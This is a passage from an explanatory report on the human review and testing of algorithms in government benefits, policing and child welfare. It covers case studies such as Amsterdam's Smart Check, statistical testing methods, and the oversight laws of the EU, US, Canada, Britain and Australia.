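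| | Flags kept | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5,850 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Reviewer who draws lots | 2,790 | 429 | 2,361 | 15% |
| Selective reviewer | 2,790 | 810 | 1,980 | 29% |

Both reviewers reject 52% of the flags, so an auditor who looked only at that percentage could not tell them apart. Yet Green describes guidance from European and British data protection authorities that treats agreeing with the algorithm too often as a sign that the review is not genuine. Rubber-stamping is a legitimate concern, but a reviewer can satisfy the guidance by rejecting flags at random. Even the selective reviewer leaves 1,980 innocent people on the list, more than twice the number of guilty ones. If every remaining flag still stops a payment, the agency needs better software or a less drastic use for it.

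American judges often override algorithms. Green cites studies from several places that found judges frequently jailed defendants whom a risk score recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. He concludes that judges tend to override scores in harmful ways.

His conclusion is stronger on race than on release. Because of selective labels, the records can't show directly whether a judge was wrong to jail someone against the algorithm's advice. The judge may also have had a lawful reason that the score doesn't include. It is harder to justify treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, although their files may still differ.

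Green also accepts that advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, even when they are bad at judging which advice to reject. A caseworker who uses the software may therefore predict more accurately than she would alone, but less accurately than the software would by itself. The agency would then have a reason to give her the software, but none to describe her as a check on it.

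### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails but may have had very little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. A moral crumple zone, however, protects the system and the organisations behind it rather than people.

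Detroit police arrested a Black man because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect, in the first known American arrest of this kind. According to Green, representatives of the three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" detective work and said face recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

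The detective's work may well have been sloppy. Green admits that the investigation could have been more thorough, and a police officer who arrests someone because of a bad match should have to explain himself. But the chief had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. A tool that is right once in 25 times might still supply leads, provided that officers investigate every match as though it were probably false. The department's leaders were responsible for making sure they did, having chosen the software, and could have trained the detectives or stopped using it. Green would ban police face recognition altogether, but someone who disagrees can still think the chief and the vendors had more to answer for than the detective.

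The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed described a "liability mismatch" in services for children with special needs, where those formally responsible for overseeing AI often lack the authority or skill to do it. Some council staff were also using ChatGPT in secret, so their managers could hardly review its output.

A reviewer may also see too little of the system to notice what is wrong with it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that uses software to decide where police patrol. The software sends more officers to districts with more recorded crime, the officers record more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. Every order looks reasonable to the person approving it. The mistake is in the goal the city set for the software, and checking orders one at a time won't reveal it. Checking Robodebt's arithmetic case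 by case would have failed for the same reason.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to read each file. If the agency's staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 5,850 flags, the work takes 1,950 hours, or a full year for one person with no holidays. At two minutes each it takes about five weeks, but nobody can read a complicated file in two minutes. An agency that plans to save money by cutting the staff who used to read those files will be tempted to allow only two minutes for each.

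In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he was talking about AI agents and computer networks, so his remark doesn't show that the department would let software decide anyone's benefits. He also wanted the agents to have minimal powers, on a network that staff monitor continuously. Ajay Phogat, a customs official at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for what happens.

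Rojas's honesty is better than a review that exists only on paper, and his point about minimal powers would be useful in a benefit office. If the agency doesn't have the resources to check flags properly, it can use them only to choose which files to open first, so that an unchecked mistake wastes an investigator's afternoon instead of leaving someone unable to pay her rent.

A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the machine. If a caseworker sees only the software's summary and score, she can check whether they are consistent with each other but not whether they are accurate. She could read the file and write down her own view before seeing the software's answer, as in the experiments with preliminary decisions. This uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, but the agency could do it for only the most serious decisions or for a random sample.

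The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, as the Australian assessors' position shows, but judges have plenty of authority and may still use it badly. The reviewer must also know enough about the subject to tell a good result from a bad one. Matthias's example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas shows the difficulty. An expert could check every diagnosis, but the software is meant for places that have no expert. Agencies that buy software because they are short of skilled staff have the same problem, and giving an unskilled employee the power to overrule the software won't solve it.

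Finally, disagreeing with the software should not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing. Some American agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before they override a score. This may prevent careless or biased overrides, and Allegheny County's staff corrected many wrong scores despite the requirement. But a tired caseworker has a good reason to accept a score if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a conversation. An agency could require a short written reason for either decision. It should also not judge staff by how many cases they close or how often they match the software, or leave the review to a company that profits from a particular outcome, as in Medicare's pilot.

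### Justifying the review as well as the software

Even a reviewer who has all of this may not catch enough mistakes, so Green wants agencies to prove, before they use the software, that their reviewers can do the job. His proposal, "institutional oversight", has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify using the algorithm. Some uses, which for Green include police face recognition, would be forbidden however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can make most of the decisions, and too much human involvement might even make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed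 cases people should normally decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The agency must also produce evidence about the reviewers. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, to find out what mistakes people make with the algorithm, and then testing the officials who will use it. After launch, the agency would keep recording overrides and check them for racial disparities.

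In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The first stage would have stopped the benefit agency, which had no test results to report. The experiments would also be expensive, and a small council might give up a useful tool because it could not afford them. Several councils using the same software could share the cost, though each would still have to check that its own staff had as much time and information as the reviewers in the experiment.

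The second stage depends on whether anyone on the elected body can recognise weak evidence. A council might approve a bad system because the report was long and the savings were attractive, and its approval could give the system the same undeserved respectability that Green says human reviewers give it now. But the report would still record who thought the review would work, and why. If a caseworker spent two minutes on the woman's file before signing the letter that stopped her benefit, a tribunal could question the manager who had decided that two minutes was enough.

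## What tests can show whether a system is fit for a particular decision?

Green's proposal depends on agencies having good evidence to put in their reports. Tests that could supply this evidence range from a few weeks' work on old files to trials that last years. It makes sense to start with the tests on old files, which can rule out a bad system before it affects anybody, although some questions require live cases.

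Before testing an AI system, an agency should ask whether it needs AI for the job. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns that too many state leaders skip this question and go straight to how they will introduce the system. A clearer form for reporting income, for example, might prevent more overpayments than fraud software would find.

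### Writing down what would count as failure

The agency should then write down its pass and stop criteria before anyone sees a result. A pass criterion is the result a system must reach to move to the next stage, and a stop criterion is the result that will make the agency withdraw it. For the fraud software, the agency might write: "On 2,000 randomly chosen files, the software must flag at least 80% of the people who committed fraud and no more than 5% of the others. If it passes, investigators may use it to choose which files to open, but it may not stop payments. We will withdraw it if fewer than one in ten flags prove correct over any three-month period."

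A manager who has spent a year on a tool can nearly always find some measure on which it did well. Written criteria make that harder, but they don't show that a system works, and an agency can set them too low. The agency should base them on how well its current process performs and how much harm an error would cause.

The news agency AP (2026) reports that Nevada's employment department had considered an AI tool that helps process unemployment appeals since the summer of 2024, but the rollout took longer because the tool was less accurate than the department wanted. The department therefore seems to have had some standard in mind. If a department in this position has no written accuracy figure, it may lower its standard as the delay gets longer.

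### Testing on the agency's own files

The first real test is local external validation, in which the agency runs the software on its own past cases. Benchmark scores can't replace it because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much those scores differ from performance in use.

If 1% of claimants commit fraud, about 1,980 of the 2,000 files in the fraud software's test belong to innocent people. If the software flags 99 of those, the agency can be fairly confident that it wrongly flags between 4% and 6% of innocent claimants. But only about 20 files involve fraud. If the software flags 18 of them, it has found 90%, as the vendor promised, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The agency could add the files of known fraudsters, but people who have already been caught may be easier to catch than the rest.

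A perfect result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a language model drafts decision letters, and checkers find no serious error in 300 of them. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean letters in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For any reasonably large number of clean cases,

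upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases.

This holds only if the agency chose the cases at random and the checkers would have noticed any error.

Suppose 15 of the 300 letters went to people from one minority group, whose files contain many translated documents. Those letters had no errors either, but a sample of 15 without errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. (The shortcut gives 20%, because it is less exact for small numbers.) The test therefore supports an error rate below 1% for claimants in general, but the rate for this group could still be nearly one in five. To support a rate below 1% for the group, the agency needs to check 300 of its letters. If the group makes up 5% of claimants, a random sample would need about 6,000 letters to include that many, so drawing a separate sample from the group is much less work.

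### Deciding the cases again

Someone has to establish the right answer for each test file. Using the agency's original decision is easiest, but it counts repeated mistakes as correct. If 15% of past decisions were wrong, software that copied all of them would score 100%, and software that got every case right would score 85%. The files may also lack outcomes for some people because of selective labels.

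In a blind re-decision, experienced officials decide the cases again without seeing the original decision or the software's answer. Two officials should decide each case independently, because the agency also needs to know how often they disagree.

Suppose two caseworkers each refuse 20 of the same 100 claims, and they reach the same decision on 84. That sounds like close agreement. But if each had picked 20 claims to refuse at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because most claims would have been granted by both. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

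kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In this example, each caseworker would have granted 8 of the 20 claims that the other refused. If the agency used one caseworker's decisions as the answer key, the other would appear to be only 84% accurate. Software that matched the first caseworker 95% of the time would reproduce her habits very well, but that isn't evidence that it decides better than her colleague.

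The agency can ask the two to discuss their differences. Some will turn out to be mistakes, such as overlooking a doctor's letter. Others will remain because the two weigh the same facts differently.

### When no agreed right answer exists

Good assessors may never fully agree on how many hours of help a frail man needs at home, but an agency can still test software that estimates them. If five assessors would give him between 10 and 14 hours a week and the software gives him 4, the agency can see a problem without knowing the exact right number. It can count how often the software's figure is outside the range that experts would defend, and compare that with how often one assessor's figure is outside the range set by the others. It can also track what happens to people afterwards, such as falls and hospital admissions, though these depend on much besides the hours of help.

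All five assessors may share a mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. If they disagree because some value safety more and others value independence more, testing can't determine who is right. Someone with the authority to make policy has to choose, and a test can then show whether the software follows that policy.

Another method is to show experts two pieces of work and ask which is better. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) used this method with Colorado's unemployment agency in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them further questions. The researchers built a language model tool to draft those questions. Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 past claims, with the tool in one week and without it in the next. Six reviewers from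 the agency then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

The early evidence favored the tool. All eight adjudicators called it useful. The reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and the originals in 31%. That difference could be due to chance, but many agencies would have bought the tool on this evidence.

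The more important comparison was between adjudicators with the tool and those without it. Reviewers showed no clear preference between their work, and the tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a saving indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers also preferred the work done without the tool to the original questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in that group may already have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial. They also had no backlog to clear and had the relevant information in one place on the screen. Comparing the tool-assisted work only with past work would have credited the tool with improvements that adjudicators also made without it.

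The trial was small, and the agency chose which adjudicators took part. As in the Canadian child welfare study, privacy limited the choice of model, and the tool used a small one based on Llama 3. The reviewers judged only the questions, and nobody measured whether claimants got more correct decisions as a result.

### Running silently on live cases

By the time an agency closes a case, someone has usually added the missing letters, so closed files used to test software may include facts that the official didn't have when she decided. A silent trial, like the one at the Boston hospitals, avoids this because the software uses only what is on file that day. It also shows how many cases the software would flag in an ordinary week, before any of those flags can hurt someone.

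A test that hides the system's output from staff can't show how they will respond to it or whether anyone will be better off. The agency running the test also needs a rule for emergencies. If the hidden output suggests that a child is in danger, somebody may have to act on it, even though that spoils the test for that case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare screening system more carefully than most cities do, and then abandoned it. Caseworkers there looked for irregularities in welfare applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening, because it wanted to investigate fewer people and be right about more of them. According to the Pulitzer Center's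 *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, analysed the model with the city's help. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the group identifies two problems with the training data: whether a case had been worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion, and more than half of the cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in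 practice.

The city first ran a "pre-pilot" on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
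| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. That measure was also nearly twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women.

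The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do. They were biased too, but mostly in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training cases. Among past applicants who had been worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the rest, they did the reverse. The gap in wrong flags by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model could pick out applications worth investigating better than a member of staff. That claim was still there in September 2025, though the page lists the system as out of use.

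A council of welfare recipients and advocates got the city to drop some of the variables, but still told it in 2022 to end the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal treatment of groups such as migrant women.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time followed by real investigations. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

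Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess flags probably came from setting the threshold too low, since the training data contained so many suspicious cases. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot was therefore too small to measure bias precisely, but it failed to confirm the earlier promise of fewer and better investigations.

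The two accounts disagree about whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had done in the past, and the Colorado trial shows how misleading that can be.

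The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, and the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. A criterion agreed beforehand could have settled whether such a result meant stopping or working on the model for another year.

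Another Dutch municipality gave up earlier, while it was still developing an improved model. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *reexamining benefit recipients*, it stopped because it could not rule out that data such as language skills were linked to nationality or origin.

### Letting chance decide where the software is used

To find out whether software improves decisions, an agency has to compare similar cases decided with and without it during the same period. The most reliable way to make the cases similar is to assign the software at random. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs. Some officials can have the software and others not, or each official can switch back and forth, as in Colorado. The software can also be assigned at random for each case, though officials may then apply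 habits learned from it to cases they decide without it. In a "stepped wedge" trial, every office eventually gets the software, but the offices start at different times, in random order. This suits an agency that can't train all its offices at once.

Switzerland ran the first randomised trial of software that recommends where to settle refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For half of the cases, the software recommended the canton that would do most for refugees' employment overall, based on facts such as age, nationality and language. For the other half, it drew a canton at random from those with places, which is close to what the Swiss authorities normally do. Officials made the final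 choice without knowing which kind of recommendation they had, and followed it 97% of the time. Both halves had the same quotas for each canton, so the software could not raise employment just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

Over their first three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The software raised that by 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 4.3 points. After exactly three years, 47.7% of the comparison cases had at least one adult in work, and the software added 5.2 points. Assuming a running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult, the researchers estimated a net gain to the government of about 1,300 francs, excluding development costs.

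The benefit came mostly from people placed in 2022 and 2023, and the researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021. They had trained the model on data from before the pandemic, and among a refugee's top-ranked cantons, a better rank had almost no relation to whether the refugee found work. Every earlier published estimate of what this approach could do had come from old placement records. The researchers did not plan the comparison between years in advance, although they had warned before seeing any results that the pandemic might weaken the model.

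Some of the researchers had invented the method they were testing, but this is less worrying than usual because the employment figures came from government registers and the researchers had registered their main measure before receiving them. It matters more that the software was compared with the normal Swiss procedure, which doesn't try to place refugees in cantons where they will find work. The trial therefore shows that prediction beats near-random placement, but not that it beats an official who knows the refugee and the local jobs. A placement that fails to help somebody find work is also a different kind of error from a wrongly stopped benefit.

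Where officials do use their own judgement, a trial can test them and the software together. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one in an American child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among the children in those families, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The hospital records are a good check because the social workers didn't write them. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, so the result supports giving this score to experienced teams but not letting it make the decision.

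### Why appeals can't replace random audits

Once a system is in general use, appeals alone are not a reliable measure of its accuracy. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 100 people appeal, and a tribunal overturns 80 of the refusals. A critic might divide the 80 by the 100 appeals and say that 80% of refusals are wrong, while the agency might divide by all 10,000 refusals and say that only 0.8% are.

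Neither figure follows from the appeals. Even if the tribunal decided all 100 correctly, nobody has checked the other 9,900 refusals. The number of wrong refusals could range from 80 of the 10,000 (0.8%), if all the unchecked ones were right, to 9,980 (99.8%), if they were all wrong. The true rate is surely somewhere in between, but the appeals alone can't narrow it down because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

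A random audit can narrow it down. If the agency draws 200 of the 10,000 refusals by lot, has experts decide them again and finds 30 wrong, its best estimate is 15%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05,

so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%, or 1,000 to 2,000 people. At an hour per file, the audit takes one person about five weeks. The margin would be almost the same if the agency refused a million claims, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. To halve it, the agency would need 800 files.

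The agency also has to sample the claims it granted, which almost nobody appeals. Its auditors sometimes have to look beyond the file, as auditing Robodebt's debts would have required.

### Testing again after a change

Test results apply to one version of the software, one set of rules and one population. If the vendor changes the model, the agency can test the new version on the files it used for the first test, provided it has not shared them with the vendor. It should compare the results case by case, because the new version can be as accurate overall as the old one but wrong about different people.

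If the law changes, the old files are still useful, but experts have to decide them again under the new rules. If the claimants change, as they might in a recession, the agency needs new files. Retraining a model on recent data does not replace testing it again. The Swiss team retrained its model about every three months, but a refugee's three-year employment record takes three years to complete, so the model could adjust only slowly to changes in the job market. Bansak and colleagues suggest using measures available sooner. An agency that does this has to check that the early measure predicts the later one, or it may repeat the mistake made with the hospital tool, which used cost as a stand-in for illness.

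### Is all this testing worth it, and could officials pass?

One objection to testing is that it takes too long. The results of the Swiss trial appeared more than six years after it began, and no vendor sells the same language model for six years. Delay can also hurt people. If the Swiss software works, some refugees in the comparison group missed out on jobs.

Those are good reasons not to demand a long trial for every system. Most of the cheaper tests take weeks, and an agency can reuse the files and expert decisions from one test to test the next model. It can also match the amount of testing to the possible harm. A local validation and a random audit may be enough for software that only chooses which files to open first, but not for software that stops payments. Amsterdam's whole experiment cost less than a quarter of what the city had hoped to save each year. Those savings never appeared,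 and without the pilot the city might have kept investigating extra people to get them.

The other objection is that human officials aren't tested this way. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. It is a fair question, but some human decisions are already tested. American unemployment agencies check a random sample of theirs every quarter, as Magesh and colleagues note. They also cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system were wrong, as were 44% of food stamp refusals. The food stamp figure includes procedural errors, so some of the people refused may not have qualified anyway. But the estimates are high enough that an agency can't assume its staff are a safe alternative.

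Testing the software and the existing process on the same cases answers much of the objection. If officials wrongly refuse 20% of claims and the software wrongly refuses 12%, the agency has a reason to prefer the software, even though 12% is far from perfect. If nobody has measured the officials' error rate, the agency can't assume it is higher than the software's.

A system that outperforms the present process may still not be good enough. An agency that wrongly refuses 12% of claims is failing many people, and it may be able to improve more cheaply than by buying software. In Colorado, adjudicators produced better questions without AI when they had no backlog and a better-organised screen, though their skill or extra care may also explain the result. Agencies should compare the system with improvements of that kind as well as with the present process.

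Amsterdam had the figures to compare its model with its caseworkers, but used them to judge only the model. It stopped using the model because of bias and went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

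## What must agencies prove under the law, and who can make them?

Amsterdam officials tested their welfare model because they wanted to know whether it worked. An agency that doesn't want to know can often legally skip testing. The European Union has postponed its main testing requirements until December 2027, and American federal agencies largely decide which of their own systems need tests. British and Australian law mostly requires explanations and appeals rather than evidence that a system works.

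### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets essential services. If the benefit agency with the "90% accurate" fraud software were in the EU, that software would be high-risk once it could stop or reclaim someone's payments.

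Before selling such a system, the vendor must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, which is sensible because the accuracy a system needs depends on its use. A bigger weakness is that the vendor usually checks its own work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that outside assessors currently have a role in only one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, biometric systems such as face recognition. For benefits systems, the vendor itself declares compliance.

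Under the European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), a public agency has a separate duty to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before using it. The agency must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to a national regulator. It does not have to report how often the system is wrong on the agency's own files, so it could complete the assessment without testing the system.

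A vendor can exempt its product from these duties by deciding that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, though the vendor must record its reasons and register the product. Software that profiles people cannot be exempted this way. The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt.

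A national regulator can order a vendor or agency to fix or withdraw a system that breaks these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

None of these duties applies to public benefits yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Without the standards, companies would have to guess what "appropriate" means. The legal summary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that if a vendor follows the standards, its product is presumed to comply.

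Systems already in use get more time to comply. Those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. The extension depends on when the vendor first sold that model, not on when a particular agency bought it. A vendor that installs one copy in November 2027 could therefore sell the unchanged product to another benefit agency in 2029, and neither copy would have to comply until August 2030.

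### What American agencies must do with "high-impact" AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test any "high-impact" AI before using it. An agency that can't see a vendor's code has to test the product by feeding in cases and observing the results. Agencies must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with their existing process, a comparison the European assessment does not require. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and offer people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate.

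These requirements are demanding on paper, and the signature records who decided to go ahead. But the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using the AI, and OMB can ask for proof of compliance. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so it offers little help to a claimant who thinks an agency has ignored it.

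It does not count software as AI if people wrote all its rules, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the testing requirements. A small, short pilot is also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves it, although the agency should let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. Each waiver needs written reasons, a report to OMB, a public summary and a new certification every year.

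An agency can avoid nearly all of this by deciding that its system isn't high-impact. AI is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses, including the detection of benefit fraud, meet this definition, but an agency can record in writing that a particular system doesn't, though it must also publish a summary of that decision. Reclassifying a system removes all of the requirements, whereas a waiver removes a particular one and lasts only while the chief AI officer keeps certifying it.

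### How a human reviewer can remove the duty to test

The phrase "principal basis" has become the main point of dispute. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision.

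Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this part. He argued that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job, even if a person makes the choice. OMB's memorandum itself says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

The personnel office has a reasonable point when the review is independent. But automation bias can make a review less independent than it looks. Under the office's reading, an agency could also avoid testing its software by relying on reviewers it has not tested either.

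### How far the agencies have complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or switch off their high-impact systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update.

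Hardly any agencies used a waiver. The Department of Energy did, for a document search tool it had already classified as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because the requirements are manageable, but agencies also have little need for them when they can reclassify a system instead.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes Medicare, classed just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Many of the rest may be office tools that affect nobody's rights. The Department of Homeland Security said a lead-generating tool built by the data company Palantir was not high-impact because it produces only address data, FedScoop reported in January. The department later took a few other uses out of the high-impact class in a fuller inventory, FedScoop found in July.

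The Small Business Administration reported in the spring that it had no high-impact AI. In September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, disagreed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot, missing from the agency's inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot did not qualify as high-impact. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services, so the inspector general seems to have the better argument. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

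Nobody outside the agency would have known to question that classification if the inspector general had not found the pilot. The published compliance fields also do not show whether an agency's tests were any good.

### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers both fixed-rule and machine-learning systems, including software that only assists an official. A federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. It must publish the result before launch and check its data for errors and unintended bias. From the second level up, the department must also have an outside expert, who may work elsewhere in government, review the system, and must publish a summary. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

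The directive leaves out national security systems and those that departments built or bought before April 2020. The government updated it in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make existing systems meet the new requirements. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending and management, issued the directive and is also responsible for dealing with departments that ignore it. Researchers could find published assessments for only a few per cent of government tools, so departments do not seem to have worried much about the consequences of ignoring the directive, although some of the tools may not make or assist decisions about people.

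British data law used to forbid significant decisions made without human involvement, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted this ban for most personal data from February 2026. An agency may now let software decide alone if the agency tells the person about the decision and lets her comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records. An agency could therefore more easily let software stop a woman's housing benefit because of her income records than let it refuse a disability claim that relies on her health records.

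Before using software for risky decisions of this kind, the agency must still write a data protection impact assessment, but it need not publish the assessment or measure an error rate. It must show the assessment to the data protection regulator in advance only if it concludes that it can't reduce a high risk. The regulator can fine a body up to £17.5 million, or 4% of a company's turnover if that is higher, but it has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies. The new safeguards do not apply if an official had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, so their scope depends heavily on how the regulator and the courts interpret that word.

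Australia's government promised a legal framework for automated decisions after the Robodebt Royal Commission, and consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025. The framework is not yet in place, so no general law requires an agency to prove that its software works. A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they automate and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. An agency would have to disclose that it uses software to set levels of home care, but not how often the software sets the wrong level.

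### How courts have tested claims about accuracy

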